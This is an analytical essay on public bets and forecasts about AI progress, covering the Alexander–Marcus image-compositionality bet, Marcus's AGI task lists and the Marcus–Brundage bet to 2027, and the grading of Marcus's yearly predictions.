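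One of Vitor's complaints was that Alexander had apologised to a number of famous people in 2022 but never to him. This was not quite fair, because the retraction from Alexander's newsletter, preserved on a wiki page titled *Edwin Chen*, includes the words "Sorry to Vitor and others". But Alexander was apologising for being wrong about the pictures, and Vitor mostly minded being left out.

The optimist in this bet made the test easier before a machine had passed it, first by changing the prompts and then by marking generously. Critics are accused of the opposite, making a test harder after a machine has passed it. Within weeks he withdrew his claim to have won, after people with no stake in the bet had looked at the pictures. That is a good reason to name an outside judge in advance, as he and Vitor had done, and to ask the judge before announcing a result.

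Vitor thought afterwards that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot". He said that the prompts had been a bit too easy and that he would have won if the bet had run for two years. The scores support the second claim, since no system had more than two accepted successes by June 2024. They also show that Alexander's original forecast of a few months was wrong. Vitor's complaint about the prompts is weaker, because he had accepted them as a fair test of the disagreement. He conceded openly but still believed that a true solution was far away.

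### Ten tries at every picture

Marcus had attacked the design of the bet as soon as Alexander first claimed to have won it. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, remarked that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. (The title refers to his suspicion that Google had given a friendly writer exclusive access. Alexander replied that he had gone around begging for someone to run his prompts, and Marcus added the reply to his post.)

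Marcus had used a similar count five months earlier. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reported that at least one of the ten images was fully right for 5 of its 14 prompts, but that none of the prompts produced ten right images. Readers need the second figure to judge how far to rely on the system, and the bet had no equivalent.

How much the ten tries help is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model gets each image right with probability *p*, and that one image has no effect on the next. It gets all ten wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so its chance of at least one success is *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. If *p* is one in five, *q* is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. To win the bet, the model has to succeed on three, four or five of the prompts, and the probability of that is

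10*q*^3(1 − *q*)^2 + 5*q*^4(1 − *q*) + *q*^5,

which comes to about 99%. So a model that is wrong four times out of five is almost certain to win. Lower rates give these results:

| Images right | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 32% |
| 1 in 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 99% |

A system that drew the right scene once in fifteen attempts would give Alexander an even chance of winning, though nobody would say it had mastered compositionality. Judging by the terms alone, Marcus was right that Alexander could win with a system that showed nothing like mastery.

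The calculation makes the bet look easier than it was, though, because it treats all five scenes as equally hard. In January 2024 DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right (22%), but nine of the eleven showed a cat in a top hat, and it lost because Alexander needed three different scenes. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, asked 169 people whether DALL-E 2's images matched much simpler prompts about basic relations, such as one object being on another, and about 22% of the images did. DALL-E 2 still scored zero on the scenes in the bet.

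GPT-4o also did much better than the terms required, getting all five scenes right on the first try. A model that gets one image in five right would do that about once in 3,000 attempts, and one that is right half the time would do it once in 32. So GPT-4o was probably right more often than not on prompts like these, and it makes little sense to credit the ten tries, which it didn't use.

Marcus's other statistical objection was that five prompts are too few. He compared Imagen's three successes out of five with tossing a coin, and said they were not much evidence of anything. The comparison is misleading, because a coin comes up heads half the time, whereas a system that ignores how the words in a prompt relate to each other will very rarely put a bell on a llama's tail. A handful of successes can therefore show that a system has improved, but not how it will do on other kinds of prompt,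 and Marcus's objection was stronger on that point. Alexander granted that Marcus had made some useful points about how sure to be after five examples.

Marcus also named a test he thought was better, Winoground, which had 1,600 items by his count. It gives a model two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the model has to match each caption to its picture. Marcus reported that humans scored about 90% and that no model tried by then had done much better than chance. Winoground tests matching rather than drawing, so it could not have replaced the bet, but unlike the bet, it has known scores for guessing and for humans.

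### "Horse rides astronaut"

Marcus's best-known test of compositionality is whether an AI can draw a horse riding an astronaut. In May 2022 Google introduced Imagen as having a "deep level of language understanding". Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, admitted to being amazed by such systems, but pointed out that Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse and not the reverse. His evidence was four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut, all of them wrong. He took the idea from an example of Pinker's, the old newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it hardly ever happens. A system can draw the usual arrangement by knowing that people ride horses, but it has to use the word order to draw the unusual one.

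Other people soon found that they could get the picture by asking for a horse on the astronaut's shoulders. Marcus had already distinguished whether a skilled user can get an image out of Imagen from whether Imagen understands the request. He cared about the second, as he had with the question about grape juice.

Marcus also took part in a broader test of DALL-E 2. In *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested the system on eight features of grammar, including word order, passives, comparatives and negation, and found it unreliable on them.

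Marcus has returned to the horse prompt several times. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he described trying it on Google's Gemini, which got one of three images right after a good deal of prompting. He concluded that the model could draw the scene but failed to interpret the phrase as a description of it. In *Image generation*, in June 2025, he gave the prompt to Imagen 4, which Google was then promoting as its best image model, and it failed four times out of four. He thought it was far better than the original Imagen in some ways, especially at writing text in pictures.

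He has not moved the goalposts on this example. In both 2022 and 2025, he asked for the same scene and wanted the system to draw it from the plain phrase.

Other systems were doing better by then. Marcus reported that OpenAI's o3 succeeded on some of the examples in his original essay. A reader of Alexander's blog asked ChatGPT about a horse riding a cowboy, and it first suggested a scene and then drew it well. Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, to avoid a picture that the developers might have trained on, and it kept drawing a tree growing out of the monkey. Alexander's reader got a similar result with a rose bush and a dog, and thought it a reasonable interpretation of a ridiculous request. When the reader clarified the request, ChatGPT put the bush on top of the dog.

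Some of Marcus's other examples are harder to interpret. He asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, and it got the time wrong. Image generators have a strong tendency to draw 10:10, the time watches show in advertisements. Marcus counts this as a failure to understand an unusual request, but Alexander's reader suspected that the problem was in the drawing. The reader asked ChatGPT to write code for a diagram of the watch, and the hands no longer pointed to 10:10, though they were still wrong. Claude got it more or less right. This is only one person's experiment, but it is a sensible way to separate the two explanations. If a model can place the hands correctly in code but not in a painting, the painting is poor evidence that it misunderstood the request.

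### Winning the bet and mastering compositionality

Marcus answered Alexander's second victory post the next day. He agreed that Alexander had won, but accused him of a motte-and-bailey argument. Marcus said Alexander had proved the modest claim that image generators could now handle five particular prompts, then behaved as though he had proved the bolder claim that they had mastered compositionality.

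Alexander had invited the charge by describing a larger bet in 2025 than the one he had made in 2022. He began his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality by June 2025". The terms did not require mastery, and in September 2022 he had explicitly said that he was not claiming it for Imagen.

But Marcus's summary of the argument, which ends "Therefore AI has mastered compositionality", leaves out the last part of Alexander's post, where Alexander reported a failure he had found himself. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the model could not get it quite right. He compared it to a person who hears a long description once and has to draw from memory, and admitted that he couldn't prove this. His main thesis was that understanding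 is pattern-matching at a greater depth, so that people and machines differ in degree. That thesis roughly predicts a model that does well on short prompts and worse on long ones. Marcus would expect the same from a system that has learned many common combinations but has no general method, so the fox picture is little evidence for one view over the other.

Marcus said it took him only a few minutes to find failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, in order from left to right: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had only two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

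This prompt is much harder than any in the bet. It contains at least ten requirements, most of them odd. A model that satisfied each one 90% of the time, independently, would satisfy all ten in about 35% of its pictures and fail four times in a row about 18% of the time. The failures could therefore come from a system that usually combines things correctly and makes occasional mistakes. Still, they show that nobody could rely on GPT-4o for a prompt of this length. A competent human illustrator, who can check the sketch against the list, would have far less trouble with it.

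Marcus also argued that GPT-4o did well on prompts that people had already discussed in public and less well on new ones, which would suggest data contamination. But he also reported that the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a new prompt about as complicated as those in the bet. The new prompts that failed were mostly longer or asked for more unusual bodies, so they may have failed because they were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

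The most useful evidence came from Davis, who published a rerun of his own tests on the same day as Alexander's post. He gave ChatGPT up to three attempts at each of 17 prompts he had tested it on in November 2024, explaining what was wrong after each failure. Most of the prompts were about unusual parts of animals and objects. ChatGPT had failed 11 of them in November, but it failed only four of those in July 2025, and its wrong answers were mostly much closer to what he had asked for. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It still gave an aeroplane with eagle's wings a pair of ordinary wings as well, and Davis concluded from its attempts at a bicycle with no wheels that it had no idea a bicycle chain is a loop. It also failed the one prompt he added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

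Davis chose the prompts years before he saw the results, included ones that earlier systems had passed, and reported the successes of a technology he is known for criticising. He called the improvement very substantial. These results are hard to explain if developers had merely patched the five scenes in Alexander's bet. The remaining failures mostly involve how objects work, such as the fact that pedals sit on opposite sides of a crank, which is a different problem from working out whether the fox or the astronaut wears the lipstick.

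Such failures continued after GPT-4o. *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discussed drawings that GPT-5 mislabelled that September. A commenter noted that the labels on a possum were in roughly the right places, but some of the lines connected them to the wrong parts of its body.

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. He had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear counterexamples that even a teenager could see, and he predicted that anyone could still find such failures easily at the end of 2027. He attributed this to "limitations inherent in LLMs". The offer is more definite than the one he made about GPT-4 in 2022, because it has a date and suggests an amount of effort. However, it doesn't limit how complicated the prompts may be, and any system will presumably fail if the prompt is complicated enough.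 A fair version would fix the length of the prompts in advance and also give them to human illustrators, with the same number of attempts. Even then, a win for Marcus would show only that the failures had lasted, and he would need other evidence that something inherent in LLMs caused them.

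## Gary Marcus's tasks for general intelligence, from the 2022 offer to the 2027 bet

When Marcus offered Alexander a bet about images that would run to the end of 2027, he already had a larger bet running to the same date. He had made it in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, ranging from following a film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus had published two earlier lists of tasks for AGI, so anyone can check whether he made the test harder as AI improved.

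### The offer to Elon Musk

The first list dates from May 2022, the day after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who brought the term into its current use, said he was happy with this definition. Marcus then predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

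- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

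Musk would win $100,000 if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others joined in. The pool had reached $500,000 by the time *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the challenge. Musk never replied. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, thought he would probably have won. In a passage preserved in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Alexander said at the time that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking Musk's place.

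In June 2024 Marcus changed the offer in one respect, adding that a single system would have to do the three tasks, since three separate systems would obviously not count as general. This makes the bet harder for a taker to win, because the 2022 wording could be read as allowing three specialised programs. But he marked and dated the addition, nobody had accepted the bet, and he had already said in the original that the point was to test the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

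Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, had asked Marcus for concrete things that deep learning would fail to do in the near future. Marcus and Davis sent him a list of tasks for 2029. (This was probably the list that Marcus says he had just written with Davis for someone working with Metaculus and then adapted for his letter to Musk.) Barnett found most of the tasks too vague to bet on. He also objected that together they amounted to AGI, and that Marcus had attached no probability to them. He asked why a method that could already write 30 lines of code should stop short of 10,000.

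Barnett was right about the vagueness. The letter doesn't specify how many films the AI must watch, how many mistakes it may make or who would mark the answers, and "reliably" could mean nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. Marcus did invite Musk to agree on ground rules first. He expected failure because deep learning copes badly with rare events, on which it has little data. That doesn't establish where between 30 and 10,000 lines the trouble should start.

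### How five tasks became ten

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. A few days later Marcus listed fourteen things he thought AI would not be able to do soon. Ordinary people do eleven of them. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, which some of the most skilled people manage occasionally.

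The table compares both lists with the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*.

| | Offer to Musk, May 2022 | List of April 2024 | Brundage bet, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understand a new novel | Yes | – | Yes |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | – | Yes |
| Make published proofs checkable by computer | Yes | – | Yes |
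| Work in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Drive in a new place, drive off-road, ride a mountain bike, clean houses, babysit, care for the infirm | – | Yes | Dropped |
| Learn almost any new video game | – | Yes | Yes |
| Write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | – | Yes | Yes |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | – | Yes | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | – | Yes | Yes |
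| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | – | Yes | Yes |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | – | Yes | Yes |
| **What AI must manage** | 3 of 5 | Any intellectual work that a human can do | 8 of 10 |
| **Deadline** | 2029 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| **Stakes** | $100,000, later $500,000 | $1 million, later $10 million | $20,000 against $2,000 |

Marcus and Brundage's list includes every task from the 2022 and 2024 lists that doesn't need a body or a vehicle, and adds no new ones. They left out the physical tasks so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had paid less attention to. The text of the bet dates the earlier proposals to 2023 and 2024, but the letter of May 2022 already included the tasks about films, novels, code and proofs.

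The wording changed a little. The film task gained requirements from the 2024 list, such as knowing when to laugh and summarising the plot without spoilers. The books, screenplays and discoveries must now come "with little or no human involvement", and under a later amendment the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times. These changes all help Marcus, though a later note to the proof task, discussed below, helps Brundage.

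### The terms and the odds

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, according to a panel of judges whom both men accept. The judges have wide discretion, and may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must judge whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, defined in the text as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If a system could do a task but nobody has tried, perhaps because there is no money in it, Brundage can still get the point. The AI may be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count, nor would a system built from scratch for one task.

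Barnett seemed to want more precise tasks. The tasks are hardly more precise than they were in 2022, but there are now judges to interpret them. Having judges should produce a result, though outsiders will find it hard to predict because much depends on how strict the judges are.

If AI manages eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Suppose Brundage thinks that AI will succeed with probability *p*. His expected gain is 2,000*p* and his expected loss is 20,000(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when

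*p* = 20,000 / 22,000 = 10/11, or about 91%.

So the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was more than 91% confident. Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance reveals very little about how confident he was. The post now has a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even point. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, winning brings that charity another $2,000 and losing costs it $20,000. But the arrangement makes losing less painful, especially if he likes the charity Marcus picks.

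A confidence of 91% was high for this list. If all ten tasks were equally hard and independent, Brundage would have to give each a chance of about 89%. They are not independent, since a better model will tend to be better at several of them. But Brundage needs eight of the ten, and three require prize-winning quality, so he can't win unless AI becomes a Pulitzer-calibre writer, an Oscar-calibre screenwriter or a Nobel-calibre scientist.

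### Whether the longer list moved the goalposts

In one way, Marcus now asks more of AGI than he did in 2022, though Brundage has no grounds for complaint because he agreed to the list before the bet began. An ordinary adult who likes films and novels and can cook would pass the 2022 test, with three tasks out of five, but probably nobody alive could pass the 2024 test. Several readers of the post by Marcus and Brundage made this objection, and one told Marcus that he had got a good deal because the prize-calibre tasks verge on superintelligence.

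In the terms used earlier, this is a raised pass mark, not a case of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Brundage wrote that doing eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that AGI required it, which leaves open that a system could do fewer and still be general. The prize-calibre tasks were added in reply to Musk's claim that AI would outdo every human, and the best humans are the right comparison for that claim. Dropping the kitchen task also removed what may well have been the hardest of the original five for a machine.

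Marcus also never withdrew the 2022 offer, which has three years left. If a single system could follow films, discuss novels and formalise proofs by the end of 2029, but could not write a book that deserves a Pulitzer, the optimists would have won under the rule Marcus wrote in 2022. If he then denied that they had won because of the book, he really would have moved the goalposts.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the 2022 tasks before 2030. The two forecasts have different deadlines, but the gap between them is a fair measure of how much harder the second list is.

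### The proof task in 2026

The evidence is strongest for the proof task. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Human proofs skip steps that readers can fill in, and they rely on earlier theorems that may not have been formalised.

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the bet had framed this task and discussed them with Davis, who had devised it. This led to a footnote that, according to its text, softens and clarifies the challenge. The test now covers only papers whose proofs rely on theorems and definitions already in the formal libraries, or can be worked back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages (the limit is still "TBA"). To pass, an AI must formalise 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

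In August 2026 Marcus quoted Davis, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, as saying that automatic formalisation still did not seem close to being solved. Davis's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to formalise Andrew Wiles's proof for two years. Davis thought it "quite safe to say" that no AI system could formalise the proof. He added that if one could do it unassisted, it would presumably finish before Buzzard.

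It did so in the same month. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* starts on 7 August and reaches the theorem about eleven days later. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told them what to do next, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the proof, compiled and checked Claude's version himself. He said that it tells us nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

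Davis deserves some credit for naming an example that could clearly prove him wrong, since most claims in this dispute are much harder to refute.

It is unclear whether this satisfies the bet. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together properly. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and three colleagues built, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group to which some of them belong. The platform maps which statements depend on which others, so that many agents can work at once. The whole system is probably not bespoke to one task, since the platform handles formalisation in general and Anthropic describes the model behind the agents as general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

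The cost also looks acceptable. Claude produced about six billion tokens, the chunks of text that such models write. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives the public price of Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens, so the output would cost $300,000. The text the agents read would add to that, perhaps by a lot, but an ordinary paper needs far less work than Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's researchers also formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days using three personal subscriptions.

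Buzzard told Anthropic that formal proofs written by AI are now robust enough for others to build on. He expects the same techniques to find and remove errors in published mathematics and to reduce referees' workload.

AI has therefore handled much harder work than the footnote requires. The test was designed so that the machine wouldn't have to build up the background theory, but Claude built a great deal of it in the Fermat project. These projects don't establish a success rate on papers chosen by someone else. A system that formalises 95% of papers correctly would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, and it would need a rate of nearly 97% for an even chance. Buzzard called the Fermat result "a big step towards" formalising the modern literature. Still, the judges have to decide what is feasible by the end of 2027, and given the evidence from late 2026, it would be surprising if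 they refused Brundage this point. It is the only one of the ten tasks that AI has come close to meeting beyond dispute.

### Games, code and discoveries

There is also evidence for three more tasks, but each leaves room for a judge to say no.

The video-game task requires an AI to learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar. One of its makers said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the plan was to create about 100 new video games, check that people could play them and then test AI systems on them without instructions. In early internal tests, no AI had beaten even one level. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the benchmark.

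That score depended on OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers. With the benchmark's default harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The main difference is that OpenAI's harness lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, which seems reasonable, since human players also remember their earlier thinking. OpenAI's setup is also nothing like a system built for one game. A stricter judge might object that the games are small puzzle worlds, and that "almost any new video game" includes fast three-dimensional ones. Marcus called the result impressive but said it was no proof of AGI. That is true, but it doesn't affect whether the result counts for this task.

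The Fermat project is also relevant to the coding task. Its 13 million lines of Lean far exceed the 10,000 the task requires, and Lean checked the finished proof.

But those lines make up a proof, and the task is presumably about ordinary software, written to a description or for a non-expert. Lean can confirm that a proof has no gaps, whereas testing a program can reveal bugs but seldom rule them out. Hardly any human software of more than 10,000 lines is free of bugs, so a judge who took "bug-free" literally would require more than the human reliability in Marcus's 2022 definition. One of the bet's first readers also pointed out that 10,000 lines could be anything from a simple website to the core of an operating system. A panel could reasonably decide that the task had been met or that it hadn't.

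The discovery task is the most interesting of the three because the evidence has changed quickly. In July, Fortune (2026) covered AI's solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, two months after an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI gave Astra a batch of open problems and it solved ten, according to the LessWrong post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*.

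Marcus granted that this was very impressive, but saw no new theory or technique in it. Davis asked how many problems OpenAI had tried. Solving ten out of ten would be amazing, he said, while ten out of 11,000 would reveal a good deal about the model's limits. He also suspected that the advertised computing cost of $2,000 left out the failures and the salaries of the people involved. These are good questions about the model's reliability, but they matter less for the bet, because scientists have plenty of failures too and the bet is only about whether AI can make such discoveries at a reasonable cost.

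Davis also proposed a yardstick, the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900. Mathematicians have solved 14 of them, about one every nine years, and Davis thought Astra's results fell far short of that standard. AI has nonetheless contributed to at least one of the problems. Anthropic says that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, produced novel mathematics, whereas its own work on Fermat checked an existing proof.

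Two doubts remain about whether any of these results wins the point. The bet requires little or no human involvement, so the judges would have to examine how much of the work people did. It also requires "paradigm-shifting" scientific discoveries, and the judges might decide that settling an old conjecture doesn't change how scientists think. Refusing the point only because there is no Nobel prize for mathematics would be petty.

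### The tasks that only people can mark

The other six tasks concern films, novels, obituaries, legal briefs, books and screenplays. They have not been tested in the way that matters for the bet, because only people can judge whether an obituary is engaging or a plot summary misses the point, whereas a proof can be checked in Lean.

Data contamination is also a danger with films and novels, and Alexander noted in 2022 that a fair test needs a novel that nobody has yet discussed. The right answer may also be unclear. One reader of the Brundage bet had just argued with friends over whether a character in *The Sound of Music* is meant to be a Nazi sympathiser, and several people who had seen the film more than five times couldn't say. Marcus replied that he would give high marks to a machine that called the question hard and set out considerations on each side, which is a sensible standard but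 not an especially high one. On the Metaculus page from January 2025, the chance that AI would pass the novel task before 2030 stood at 99%.

Success on the obituary and brief tasks depends mostly on whether the AI makes things up. Another reader complained that the bet doesn't specify how many times the AI must succeed, so someone could produce one brief without errors by luck and claim the point. A system that invents a case in one brief out of 50 would write 20 briefs without inventing any about two-thirds of the time, but 200 briefs less than 2% of the time. The bet specifies 20 papers for the proof task but leaves the number of briefs to the judges.

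Marcus thinks invention is still the main weakness. In September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put not making things up first among the things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with. (He also noted that Musk had ignored both of his million-dollar offers.)

The books and screenplays are even harder to judge. Many good books never win a Pulitzer, so the lack of a prize wouldn't show that an AI's book fell short, and winning one would depend on the competition's rules as well as the writing. One reader suggested mixing unpublished AI works with human works of prize-winning standard and seeing whether judges could tell them apart. That would be a decent test if nobody had edited the AI's drafts or picked the best of many.

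### What Marcus expects now

Marcus had predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that he would be surprised if GPT-6 Astra could manage even five. The following month, commenting on the model, he said that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. The user gleem reproduces these comments in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

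If "succeeded" means passing the exact test in the bet, he may have been right, since formalising one enormous proof is not the same as formalising 20 papers out of 20. But the bet is about what is feasible, and by that standard his count of "none" was too low once Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Marcus also argues that AI does well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, so developers can generate unlimited practice problems and train on the ones their models get right. Nobody can do that for military strategy, or presumably for obituaries. He has said this since at least January 2025, and it fits the record so far, in which the strongest results are in proofs and games. That support is weaker than it looks, because the tasks a computer can mark are also the ones for which people publish scores. AI could be much better at summarising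 films than published results show.

Brundage needs eight of the ten points to win. Even if the judges give him the points for proofs, games, code and discoveries, he needs four of the other six, including at least two from films, novels, obituaries and briefs. He needs all four of those if AI can't write a prize-calibre book or screenplay by the end of 2027. The 83% chance that Metaculus gave Marcus predates the 2026 results, so it is no longer much of a guide. But the tasks on which AI has improved most since then are mostly not the ones that will decide the bet.

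## Gary Marcus's yearly predictions and who scored them

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, including the forecast that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. He has made such lists since 2022 and usually grades them himself. By his count, he is nearly always right. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded one of the lists at Marcus's request and gave him less than half marks. They agreed on many of the facts and disagreed mainly about what the predictions had meant.

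### The predictions about GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, a few months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He guaranteed that it would blow people's minds, but expected it to disappoint them on closer inspection. He predicted that it would still make stupid errors that nobody could foresee, reason unreliably and hallucinate, or fluently state made-up things. Programmers would not be able to feed its output reliably into other software. It would not be AGI, and without outside help it would not even beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Alignment, or getting the model to follow human values, would remain unsolved. His seventh prediction was that scaling would help only up to a point, and that within a decade the field would turn to combining language models with other techniques.

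When OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus called it both "amazing" and "a failure". Two years after making his predictions, he judged in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that they had largely held for every model released in 2024 as well, with the seventh still pending. He was probably right about GPT-4, which certainly continued to hallucinate. But words like "reliably" are as vague in these predictions as in his offer to Musk, so a model could have improved enormously without proving him wrong.

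Marcus wrote in the list that GPT-4 would "solve many of the individual specific items used in prior benchmarks" and still trip up on longer and more complex problems. GPT-4 then answered all fifteen of the old prompts that Alexander had collected. Marcus had said beforehand that this sort of result would happen and would not change his mind, so he was not moving the goalposts when he refused to be impressed by it.

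In 2025, shortly before GPT-5 was released, Marcus republished the list in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He explained at the end that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", trimmed a few lines and kept nearly everything else. "I was right on the money then," he wrote. The republished list shows that he had kept his standards the same. It also shows that his predictions depended little on how good the model was, since he thought the same words would fit two models released more than two years apart.

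The lines Marcus cut included one of the more specific predictions on the original list, that GPT-4 would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice. He may have only wanted a shorter post, but a reader who compares the two versions can't tell whether he still believed the prediction.

### Habryka's marks for 2024

Marcus posted his seven predictions for 2024 in a single tweet that March. At the end of the year he called them all "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

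Habryka wrote down an opposite for each prediction and asked which of the two was closer to the truth. He then gave each prediction a mark between 0 and 1:

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 | There were at least 20, from more than ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 0 | Reasoning models were the biggest advance in years |
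| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Debatable, but the same few companies stayed in front |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were adopting AI as fast as any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Profits across the industry were very high, and fewer companies shared them |
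| **Total** | **3.25 of 7** | |

A moat is an advantage that competitors can't quickly copy. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for a score of four out of seven, but that five would be hard to justify. Marcus called the marking uncharitable and the product of motivated reasoning.

Marcus was most annoyed by the zero for his GPT-5 prediction. He said that almost everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he had taken a risk by disagreeing. Prediction markets largely support him. In January 2024, traders put the chance of GPT-5 being released before January 2025 at 76%, and in May the median forecast for its release was still December. It was not released until August 2025.

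However, Marcus had written "No massive advance" with GPT-5 in brackets after it, and Habryka scored the prediction on the words outside the brackets. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were much better than GPT-4 at mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, and Habryka thought this mattered more than their names. One commenter pointed out that if OpenAI had named one of its reasoning models GPT-5, Marcus's prediction could have gone from true to false without any change in the technology.

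Other commenters sided with Marcus. One remembered 2024 as a year of growing doubt about language models, when scaling seemed to help less after GPT-4. Another suspected that OpenAI had released the reasoning models to distract investors from its failure to produce a good enough GPT-5. Someone also suggested a wording that would have avoided the argument: in 2024, no company will release a system that improves on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, with the improvement coming from training a larger model. That prediction would have been right, though the commenter doubted that many people would have disagreed with it.

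Marcus had the better argument about profits. Habryka counted Nvidia, which makes the chips and was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent between them. But "split 7–10 ways" obviously refers to the makers of the 7–10 models, and even a commenter who rejected Marcus's other complaints accepted this one. Marcus's prediction of modest profits still wasn't right as worded, and was if anything too optimistic, because by his own account most of these companies had lost money.

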